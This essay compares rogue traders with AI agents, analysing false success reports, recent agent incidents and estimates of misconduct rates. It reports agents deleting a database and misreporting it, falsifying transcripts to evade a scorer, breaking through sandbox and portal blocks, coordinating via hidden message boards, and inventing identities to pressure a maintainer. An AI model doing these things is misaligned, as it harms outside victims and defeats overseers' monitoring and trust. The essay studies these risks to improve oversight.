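An AI agent can behave as if it feared dismissal even if it has no such fear. Developers train models partly by scoring their work and making high-scoring behavior more likely. If the scorer cannot tell a real success from a convincing false claim of success, training can reinforce false reports.

Suppose a report of success earns 1 point and an admission of failure earns 0. A check catches a false report with probability q and imposes a penalty p. The average score for a false report is

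(1 − q) × 1 − q × p

If the check catches 10 percent of false reports and the penalty is 1 point, a false report earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, while an honest admission earns nothing. The developer could make honesty score better by raising the penalty above 9 points, giving more than 0.8 points for an admission, or catching more than half of the false reports.

Zhang and colleagues describe a test in which an agent that faked a result received a higher score for task completion than one that reported a problem. A user asked agents to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and said that it had sent the label. The scores were used for testing, not training, but a developer who trained on scores like these would be rewarding the forgery.

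Guo and colleagues also suspect that training favors answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents may treat a tool's error message as a minor obstacle because it is often a line of text with no instruction to stop. They did not test either explanation. They found that OpenAI's GPT-5 never passed off a fake file as genuine when the requested document did not exist, and thought OpenAI's training against deception was the likely reason. But GPT-5 still failed to mention a broken file reader in 62.5 percent of cases, the average for all 11 models, so training against one kind of deception may leave another largely intact.

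Banks have a similar problem when they pay traders on reported profits, but a trader usually knows what he hopes to gain from a false report. A model might produce one because similar reports scored well in training. In that case, changing how developers score honest failures might reduce false reports, but removing the threat of replacement would not.

### Is concealed error the right model?

One view is that concealed error is the most likely form of misalignment, because it requires only an ordinary failure and a habit of reporting success. Researchers have found it in many models doing routine work. It could cause serious harm even if the agent has no plans beyond its current task. For example, a doctor may rely on a medical record that the agent invented to replace a missing one.

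The opposing view is that such cases provide little evidence about the most dangerous systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the worst human insiders have adopted a subtly wrong version of their organization's goals, yet seem loyal, do valuable work and pass every audit. An AI agent with similarly wrong goals might behave well until it met a situation that its tests had not covered. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's scenario would behave well deliberately, to gain people's trust. Neither kind of system has to start with a mistake that it wants to hide.

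According to the survey, no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This follows from the survey's definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly when tested, so it isn't evidence of how many exist. The claim is also too strong as practical advice, because a developer can improve a test that has missed something. Still, Claude Opus 5's result of zero percent in one experiment doesn't rule out hidden aims, and Gemini's false report about emails doesn't show that it wants power.

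Anthropic's experiments come closer to the second view, since the models acted strategically against people who stood in their way. But in the blackmail scenario they were responding to an imminent threat. Anthropic noted that a model might act before a threat became imminent, and that its experiments had not explored this.

The two possibilities call for different checks. A company can look for concealed errors by comparing every failed action in an agent's log with what the agent told the user. An agent that pursues influence may have no failed actions, so the company would need to monitor what access, money and information it acquires, including when its work is going well.

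Researchers also hope to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that caught 57 percent of runs with false claims, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless turns. Runs in their experiment averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, the detector would flag about 28 percent of honest runs of that length (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The detector used the internal activity of a different model as that model processed a transcript of the run. It could therefore detect signs of a false report in the transcript, but not an aim that the original model had kept out of the transcript.

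Rogue traders are a reasonable comparison for the first view, because many of them hid a failure and then had to keep hiding it. A spy who joins an organization to betray it is a better comparison for the second, and a rate calculated from trading losses would not include him.

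## What incidents with deployed AI agents show

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice. Agents have also gone beyond what their users or developers allowed in several other recent cases. There are too few cases, disclosed too unevenly, to estimate how often this happens, but each can be examined the way the inquiries examined Leeson and Kerviel.

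| Case | Task | What the agent did beyond it | Concealment | How it came to light | Time to discovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build software for a customer | Deleted a live database | Wrongly said the data was unrecoverable | The customer noticed | Within a day | The customer recovered the data |
| Meta, March 2026 | Analyze a technical question | Posted its answer without approval | None known | Staff dealt with the exposed data | About 2 hours | Engineers could see data they had no right to see |
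| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | Entered three real organizations' systems | Unclear | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 | 4 months at most | Unauthorized access |
| Google, May 2026 | Cybersecurity test | Entered three real companies' systems | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September | 5 months at most | Unauthorized access |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Research medical spending | Entered a government statistics portal | None known | OpenAI searched its old records | About 8 weeks | Access to non-public files, but no known patient records |
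| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | Entered another company's systems | Agents altered parts of some transcripts | The victim found the break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents | 9 days | Agents ran code on 41 servers and copied private code |

The times for Anthropic and Google run until the companies spoke publicly, so they may have noticed much sooner.

### Mistakes in ordinary use

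Only the Replit and Meta agents were doing everyday work. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Lemkin also said that it had invented records of fictional people and misreported test results. Researchers have found the same kind of false reporting in experiments.

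At Meta, an employee asked an in-house agent to analyze a question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer without the employee's approval. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this gave engineers unauthorized access to sensitive company and user data for almost two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but blamed human error, because the agent had changed nothing itself and the employee who followed its advice knew it came from a bot. That fairly explains how the data became exposed, but the agent still had no permission to post.

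Futurism also describes an agent that nearly wiped the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, while ignoring her instructions to stop. It reports at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business in 2025 after an AI coding tool made mistaken changes. In all these cases the damage was easy to see, so people found it quickly, as Knight's staff did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents had permission to attack only their assigned practice targets.

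Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages in a service meant for installing software, and they used flaws in that service to reach the internet. From July 11 to July 13, they broke into Hugging Face.

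Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active. The well-known rogue traders mostly worked alone, or at most with an assistant. Hanson listed coordination among agents as something that makes delegation harder, and here copies of a few models coordinated without anyone arranging it.

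Accounts differ on whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized that the attack was outside their tasks but joined it anyway. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution." Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, and Kerviel did not set out to harm his bank either.

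### Alerts that staff closed

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes a series of warnings much like those at Société Générale. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the software service. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They removed the agents' access, fixed the weakness they had found and restarted the tests on July 7. By July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet.

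Société Générale's staff had also corrected each anomaly without finding out what caused it. But Kerviel lied to them, whereas nobody gave OpenAI's staff a false explanation, and they had most of the evidence in their own systems. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although the other team had seen it in May.

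Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, after a separate alert on July 19.

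The time to discovery therefore depends on the starting date and on whose knowledge counts, as it did at Daiwa. The attack on Hugging Face took nine days to trace. But an agent had left the first message on an unauthorized board on May 12. Measured from that date, OpenAI as a company took ten weeks to understand the problem, although at least one of its teams had seen part of it within about two weeks.

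### Hiding from the scorer

Some agents did try to conceal what they had done. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Agents that had already seen an answer called themselves "poisoned". Wijk and colleagues found that agents extensively researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

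This resembles a rogue trader's cover-up more than the other incidents do. An agent broke a rule, believed it would fail the task if discovered, and then broke more serious rules to avoid that. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions, which would make the attack simple cheating. Some "poisoned" agents volunteered for experiments that might make them fail, much as a trader who already expects to lose his job might make another bet because he has little left to lose. But the agents took these risks to gather information for the group, while the trader is trying to save himself.

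The scorer OpenAI used did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents gained nothing by covering their tracks. They were hiding from the scorer, and no one has shown that they were hiding from OpenAI's security staff. Their messages were on OpenAI's systems, and they described the attack openly in the reasoning that OpenAI records. The false passages in the transcripts probably had little to do with the delay.

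### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had given the agent that broke into the Australian website a much more ordinary task, researching spending on medicine. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public product. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Then, on June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. When the portal blocked it, the agent found a way around the blocks. "There were blocks which were clearly coming back [and] telling the AI agent, 'no'," Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

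OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent did read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents the government gave parliament in November, shows where the delays occurred. OpenAI's security team was reviewing billions of past runs and had recorded the incident by August 12, about eight weeks after it happened. The company told no one in Australia for another four weeks, until September 10, when it emailed a public inbox for reports of security flaws. Staff found the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

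The government had not noticed the break-in either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI found the evidence in its own records, so the agent had not destroyed it, and the company could have found it in June if it had been looking.

### Lags and concealment periods

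Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli each deceived their employers for 30 to 35 months. None of the AI incidents in the table went undiscovered for more than five months, and OpenAI discovered the two best-documented ones after nine days and about eight weeks respectively.

Only short deceptions by AI agents could have come to light by now, as with recent trading frauds, so these incidents don't show that companies catch AI agents sooner than banks catch traders. An agent that began hiding something when Replit's agent deleted the database would have to keep hiding it until March 2028 to match the length of Leeson's deception.

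The agents also work much faster than rogue traders. A trader usually adds to his position over months, so catching him early can prevent most of the loss. The agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, roughly one every six seconds. The Hugging Face attack had been over for a week when OpenAI traced it. Discovering the Medicare break-in earlier would have let the government fix the portal sooner, but would not have stopped the agent from reading the files.

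The more important difference is the cause of the delay. A concealment period measures how long an agent defeats its principal's checks, but in the Medicare case the principal went eight weeks without checking, and most of the delay over Hugging Face seems to have had the same cause. A lack of checking is easier to fix than concealment. A company that automatically reviews every run as it happens could cut the eight weeks to minutes, and OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test that claim, because OpenAI's own report was outside the scope of their work.

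Closer monitoring might also change how agents behave. The agents in July studied ways to falsify their transcripts because they thought something would read them. If agents come to expect security monitors too, some may try to deceive those monitors, and the lag would then become a true concealment period.

### How well the pattern fits

In all six incidents an agent exceeded its authority, though Meta disputes how much that mattered. This only weakly supports the comparison with rogue traders, because an agent that stayed within its authority would not be on the list. Late discovery is more informative, because an incident could be on the list without it. The incidents were discovered late in both OpenAI cases and possibly at Anthropic and Google, but not at Replit or Meta.

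None of the agents built up a hidden loss that kept growing. The Medicare agent got its data and stopped. At Hugging Face, the agents' access expanded quickly from a few exposed passwords to control of several systems, but they were not trying to recover a loss, and nothing forced them to double their stakes. Most individual agents also had little time, because an agent stops when its run ends, whereas a trader returns to his losses the next day.

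The agents partly got around that limit by leaving notes. One that had started work on July 8 passed its research to a new agent with the same task, and the new agent then took over much of the coordination. On July 19, agents in a separate test found access keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control of the software service. If agents can leave information where others will find it, those others may continue a run's work after it has been stopped.

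The money at stake was small by the standards of trading scandals. The main known harms to OpenAI were the work of rebuilding its systems and delays in training new models. But none of these agents controlled a trading account, so the incidents are poor evidence about how much money an agent could lose if it did.

Several of the cases arose in tests, which limits what they show about ordinary use. OpenAI had removed safeguards and told the agents to attack software. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that Anthropic had left its test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Someone could fairly say that these companies built an unusual hazard and failed to contain it. The Medicare case did less damage but is harder to dismiss, because looking up public statistics is a typical task for a commercial agent. That agent also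 ran without the usual safeguards, though, so the case does not show how often a public product would do the same.

### What companies disclose

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification. Google's case is barely documented. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* ("OpenAI's AI agent hacked an Australian government site"), an article about Medicare on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, covers it in two sentences at the end.

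Voluntary disclosure probably affects which kinds of incident become public, as well as how many. A company has more reason to disclose a break-in if the victim might find out anyway. Suppose agents cause 10 incidents at outside organizations and 100 inside the companies that run them. If the public learns of eight of the first group and five of the second, outside incidents make up 62 percent of known incidents but 9 percent of all incidents. False reports of success, the most common failure in experiments, would rarely become public, because a company that believes such a report doesn't know there is anything to disclose.

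A SailPoint survey cited by ITPro suggests that many incidents stay private, since 39 percent of respondents said that AI agents had accessed systems without authorization. But SailPoint sells software for controlling access, and an agent opening the wrong folder could count the same as one breaking into a government website.

The timing of the incidents is also unreliable evidence. Those at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI happened between April and July and became public between July and September. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face. The cluster may therefore reflect increased searching as much as increased misconduct. Similarly, one rogue trader's exposure may have led banks to look for others.

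The investigations are also less independent than the best inquiries into trading losses. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits it gave them, and they spent only six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, although they said they had noted anything important that it removed. They had to rely heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their findings about what the agents did are still the best available. OpenAI's response to the warnings was outside their scope, so the explanation for the missed alerts comes from OpenAI alone.

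Australia has released even less. On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks such cases. Britain's inquiry into Barings and even Société Générale's report on itself gave outsiders far more to check. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies would get some protection from penalties if they reported incidents promptly. That would give them a reason to disclose incidents that no victim had noticed.

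### Agents that attackers control

Some incidents reported as "rogue AI" may involve agents that did what their principals wanted. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an autonomous agent that tried to steal cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company, and related attacks that obtained credentials from two other companies. If a criminal directed the agent, the incident is more like burglary than rogue trading. The same applies to the data breach that Spain's regulator attributed to an AI agent in September.

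*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents that reportedly entered Anthropic's systems through another company's software. The victim of such a break-in can see that an agent was responsible but may not know at first who was running it. Hugging Face was in that position for several days in July, and the intrusion turned out to come from a test that had escaped its owner's control. Anyone counting unauthorized conduct by AI agents should therefore leave such cases unclassified until someone establishes who gave the agent its task.

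## Turning rogue trading rates into estimates for AI agents

Suppose traders caused 10 huge unauthorized losses in 30 years. Depending only on what one divides those 10 losses by, one could estimate that 30,000 AI agents will cause a comparable disaster about once in ten years or about 13 times a year.

### The choice of denominator

The figures in this example are illustrative. If 100,000 traders worked throughout the 30 years, dividing events by exposure gives a rate of

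10 ÷ (100,000 × 30) ≈ 3.3 per million trader-years

If each agent running all year counts as one trader, 30,000 agents would cause 0.1 events a year.

One could count banks instead of traders, since a bank decides whom to hire and what to check. With 10 events at 50 banks over 30 years, the rate is 0.0067 per bank-year. At that rate, we would expect 0.07 events a year across 10 AI firms, whether each firm runs a hundred agents or a million.

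The estimate is much higher if we count decisions. A trader who makes 100 decisions on each of 250 working days makes 25,000 a year, so the 10 events came from 75 billion decisions. An agent that acts every ten seconds, day and night, takes about 3.2 million actions a year. The 30,000 agents would together take about 95 billion actions a year and, at the traders' rate per decision, cause about 13 events.

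The right denominator for a rate is whatever the number of cases rises in proportion to, which depends on the kind of failure. Any order can trigger a software fault, so a firm that sends twice as many orders has roughly twice as many chances of a failure like Knight's. A deception like Leeson's needs a person with something to hide and a way to hide it, so a trader who places 1,000 orders a day may not be ten times as likely to start one as a trader who places 100. Comparing busy desks with quiet ones would help settle this, but five known cases above $1 billion are too few.

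Even an agent-year is a doubtful match for a trader-year. Anthropic found that the longest-running sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, worked for just over 45 minutes before stopping. If every run were that long, running 30,000 agents for a year would take about 350 million runs. No single run would be long enough for a deception like Leeson's, so later runs would have to continue it. Agents on a company's internal systems may run for much longer.

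### Replacing the invented inputs

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company oversees its own agents. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds, which is an eighth of the pace assumed above.

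There have been five rogue trading cases above $1 billion since 1990, four of them at banks, and this count can replace the invented figure of 10. The numbers of traders, banks and decisions per trader are still assumptions.

| Unit of exposure | Events a year in the illustration | Events a year with the known cases and Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| One trader or agent working for a year | 0.1 | 0.04 |
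| One firm operating for a year | 0.07 across ten firms | 0.02 across ten firms |
| One decision | 13 | 0.65 |

The highest estimate is now about 30 times the lowest, compared with almost 200 times in the illustration. If there were 200,000 traders, the trader and decision estimates would both halve.

The decision estimate also counts opening a file the same as buying shares. Most of what a coding agent does is easy to undo. According to *Anthropic Reveals How Autonomous AI Agents Really Are In The Wild*, a summary of Anthropic's study of agents in use, only about 0.8 percent of the agents' actions looked irreversible. If the same percentage applied to Anthropic's internal agents and only irreversible actions counted, the estimate would fall from 0.65 to 0.005 a year, making it the lowest of the three.

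These estimates also cover only one company's agents in one month. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that usage is rising rapidly. A forecast for the whole industry would need exposure figures from every large developer and would go out of date quickly.

### Cases that nobody found

The true rate of rogue trading is the known rate divided by the share of cases that become known. If banks discover half of all rogue traders, the true rate is twice the known one. Nobody knows that share, because traders who win their money back can escape notice. Those traders do not cause losses, so the correction matters much more for a forecast of unauthorized conduct than for a forecast of billion-dollar losses.

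The share of AI agent activity that a company reviews gives some idea of how much it could miss. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2 percent sample of some of its internal traffic, and that the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests happened in that traffic. At that rate, each bad run has a 1-in-500 chance of being reviewed. With ten bad runs, the chance of reviewing at least one would be about 2 percent. At OpenAI, outside testers found that about 10 percent of the coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If the unreviewed traffic resembled the rest, correcting for it would raise the count of bad runs by only about 11 percent.

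The measured rate also depends on the detector. Anthropic's systems screen every action before an agent carries it out, and in August they blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate monitor that reviews selected records afterwards flagged one or two cases per 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The two systems may count different units, so the gap does not show that the screening missed almost everything. A blocked action may also be an innocent mistake by the agent or an error by the screen rather than misconduct.

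### Authority and monitoring

A written limit doesn't reliably show how much an agent can do. Kerviel could far exceed his desk's limit because nothing stopped the orders. For an AI agent, the relevant measure is what its accounts and passwords let it do, even if its instructions allow less.

Monitoring also varied widely among traders. In March 2007, while his desk had no direct manager, Kerviel formally approved the monthly results of his own main trading account, according to Société Générale. Many AI agents are supervised more closely than that. In the study of agents in use, about 73 percent of tool calls, the requests by which an agent uses other software, appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. If people stopped every harmful action they supervised, a forecaster could multiply the rate by 0.27 to count only the unsupervised calls. But people often approve things without reading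 them, as Citigroup's trader did, so the right multiplier could be close to 1.

Such adjustments quickly add uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster guesses how agents differ from traders in authority, monitoring and motive, and each guess could be wrong by a factor of three. If all three are wrong by that much in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, the typical combined error is still a factor of about seven (3 raised to the power √3).

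### The average loss

The expected cost per year is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss. At the exchange rates of the time, the five trading losses above $1 billion were roughly $1.1, $1.4, $2.3, $2.6 and $7.2 billion, an average of $2.9 billion. Without Kerviel's $7.2 billion loss, the average is about $1.9 billion.

The average is even less certain than this suggests. Suppose the chance of exceeding a loss x is proportional to 1 ÷ xᵃ, as in the earlier formula. If a is greater than 1, the average of all losses above $1 billion is a ÷ (a − 1) billion dollars. The usual way to estimate a is to divide the number of losses by the sum of their natural logarithms, measured in billions:

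a = 5 ÷ (ln 1.1 + ln 1.4 + ln 2.3 + ln 2.6 + ln 7.2) ≈ 1.19

This gives an average of about $6 billion, twice the observed average, because it allows for larger losses that have not happened yet. A standard correction for small samples replaces the 5 with 4, which lowers the estimate of a to 0.95 and makes the average infinite.

A forecaster can avoid this by setting a maximum loss. With a equal to 1 and a maximum of C billion dollars, losses above $1 billion average (1 + ln C) billion dollars, which is $3.3 billion if C is 10 and $5.6 billion if C is 100. A company that knows the most its agent could spend or destroy therefore has better information about severity than the five trading cases provide.

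### Rates measured in tests

Researchers can also observe AI agents directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs (8.2 percent). In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

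AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go outside the task's intended scope to solve the challenge. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for more than the task required. AISI does not know when the agents realized they were dealing with real people, and it says it cannot tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

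To turn a test rate into a deployment rate, one has to know how often real tasks resemble the test:

deployment rate = share of tasks like the test × rate in the test + share of other tasks × rate in those tasks

If one real task in 10,000 resembled AISI's challenge and agents never misbehaved in the others, they would misbehave in about 8 of every million tasks in deployment. The one in 10,000 is invented, and AISI's test gives no way to estimate the true share. The second part of the formula, misbehavior in the other tasks, could also be large, because real tasks may offer temptations that the test did not.

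Live in the Future, a website, left out this step. It took a rate of one escape in 47,002 sessions from cybersecurity tests (unrelated to Anthropic's similar figure for blocked decisions) and applied it to 10 million sessions a day, which gave about 77,700 escapes a year. It then assumed that every escape would cost as much as an average data breach, $4.88 million, for a total of $379 billion a year. The site acknowledged that the calculation had limitations, but the total depends entirely on these two assumptions.

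Records of ordinary work avoid some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to look for misconduct in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from a public collection and the rest from the work of Transluce, the research group where Zhang works. The judge looked for "monitor evasion", which means weakening checks or reviews without the user's permission, and "overselling", which means making work seem more complete or certain than it was. A case was severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use.

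| Measurement | What it counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Unsanctioned actions against outsiders | Run | 8.2% |
| Zhang, public sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Session | 1.9% |
| Zhang, Transluce's sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Session | 0.0% |
| Zhang, public sessions | Severe overselling | Session | 1.8% |
| Zhang, Transluce's sessions | Severe overselling | Session | 0.1% |
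| Anthropic's screening | Blocked decisions | Decision | 0.002% |

At a rate of 1.9 percent, Transluce's 3,671 sessions would have included about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion. They included at most one, since their rate rounds to 0.0 percent. The two groups of sessions may have differed in their models, tasks or users, so a company can't assume that either rate applies to its own agents.

These measurements do not contradict the much lower rates from rogue trading, because they count much smaller events. The known trading cases imply a billion-dollar loss about once in 18.5 billion decisions, while Anthropic's screening blocked one decision in 47,000. The two rates would be consistent if about one in 400,000 blocked decisions would otherwise have led to a disaster on that scale, but neither set of figures can show whether that is true.

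### Copies that fail together

Suppose one trader in 10,000 would hide a loss if he had the chance. A group of 30,000 traders would contain about three such people. Now suppose one AI model in 10,000 would hide a loss, and a company runs 30,000 copies of a single model. The expected number of copies that would hide a loss is still three, but almost certainly none of them would, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that all of them would.

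Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because they work on different tasks. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the agents are independent and 1 if they all behave alike. The number of independent agents that would provide the same information as n correlated ones is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is only 0.01, 30,000 agents provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. The 0.01 is invented, but the example shows how even a weak common cause can make a large sample much less informative.

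AISI's test suggests that the rate of unsanctioned actions depends on the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3 percent), and the other five models in none of their 44. If every run had been independent and equally likely to include an unsanctioned action, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least 9 of the 10 runs with one would have been about 1 in 3,000.

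But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used what it had left. AISI therefore considers the 19 actions a few connected behaviors, most of them from a single sustained effort. Counting the affected runs as 9 separate failures by Mythos 5 exaggerates the evidence against it.

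Correlation between failures does not change their expected number, but it makes a long period without failures less reassuring and a single failure more dangerous. A company that finds one agent falsifying records should check every copy that has had a similar task, whereas a bank that discovers one rogue trader has no strong reason to think that its other traders are hiding losses.

### Updating the estimate

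A forecaster can begin with the trading rate and revise it as AI agents build up a record of their own. A common method represents uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They act like a number of past events and the exposure that produced them, so the estimated rate is α ÷ β. After k new events in t agent-years, the estimate becomes

(α + k) ÷ (β + t)

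In the illustration, α is 10 and β is 3 million. After a year in which 30,000 agents cause no event, the estimate barely falls, from 3.33 to 3.30 per million agent-years. If they cause one event, it rises only to 3.63. The estimate changes so little because the method assumes that a trader-year is as informative about AI as an agent-year.

Someone who thinks traders are a poor guide to AI agents can multiply both parameters by a weight below 1. This keeps the initial estimate the same but lets new evidence change it more.

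| Weight on trading record | α | β | Estimate after a year with no event | Estimate after a year with one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3,000,000 | 3.3 per million | 3.6 per million |
| 10% | 1 | 300,000 | 3.0 per million | 6.1 per million |
| 1% | 0.1 | 30,000 | 1.7 per million | 18.3 per million |

With a weight of 1 percent, one disaster multiplies the estimate by 5.5, and a year without one halves it. The weight is a judgment about how similar traders and agents are. That similarity is the main disagreement, and readers can miss it when it appears only as a technical setting, so anyone who uses the method should show results for several weights.

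The table also assumes that the agents are independent. If 30,000 agent-years provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, a year without incidents lowers the estimate in the last row from 3.33 to 3.32 per million, which is almost no reassurance.

Old agent-years lose value as evidence when models change. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Suppose a forecaster halves the weight of each agent-year every year, and a company always runs 30,000 agents. The company's effective record cannot exceed 30,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 60,000 agent-years, however long it goes without a disaster.

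The reason for a good record also matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of its own risks. Diario TI reports that the reviewers judged the risk low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because the safeguards were strong. If so, years without a disaster are weak evidence of how safe more capable models would be under the same safeguards. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

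### What insurance prices could add

Insurers also have to estimate these risks, and they lose money if they charge too little. They have sold banks cover against unauthorized trading, but they negotiate the premiums privately, so outsiders can rarely use them as evidence.

Insurance prices would provide a useful check on the estimated rate. At the illustrative rate of 3.3 per million trader-years, a bank with 2,000 traders has about a 0.67 percent chance of a large case each year. If the bank buys $100 million of cover and every large case leads to a claim for the full amount, the expected claims are about $670,000 a year. An insurer that expects to pay out 60 percent of its premiums in claims would charge about $1.1 million a year. If insurers charged $5 million, they would either believe the rate was about 4.5 times as high or want extra payment because they were unsure of it.

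That extra payment could be large for AI agents. If 1,000 companies each bought $10 million of cover for agents built on the same model, one flaw could lead to $10 billion of claims at once. The insurer would charge customers for the capital it held in reserve, so the premium would exceed the average loss. Exclusions lower the premium, because it doesn't reflect losses the policy won't cover. For example, a policy limited to unauthorized trading might not have covered JPMorgan's losses in 2012, because the traders' superiors had approved the strategy. The premium for a similar policy on AI agents would leave out any damage an agent did while following its instructions.

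### Whether to use the reference class

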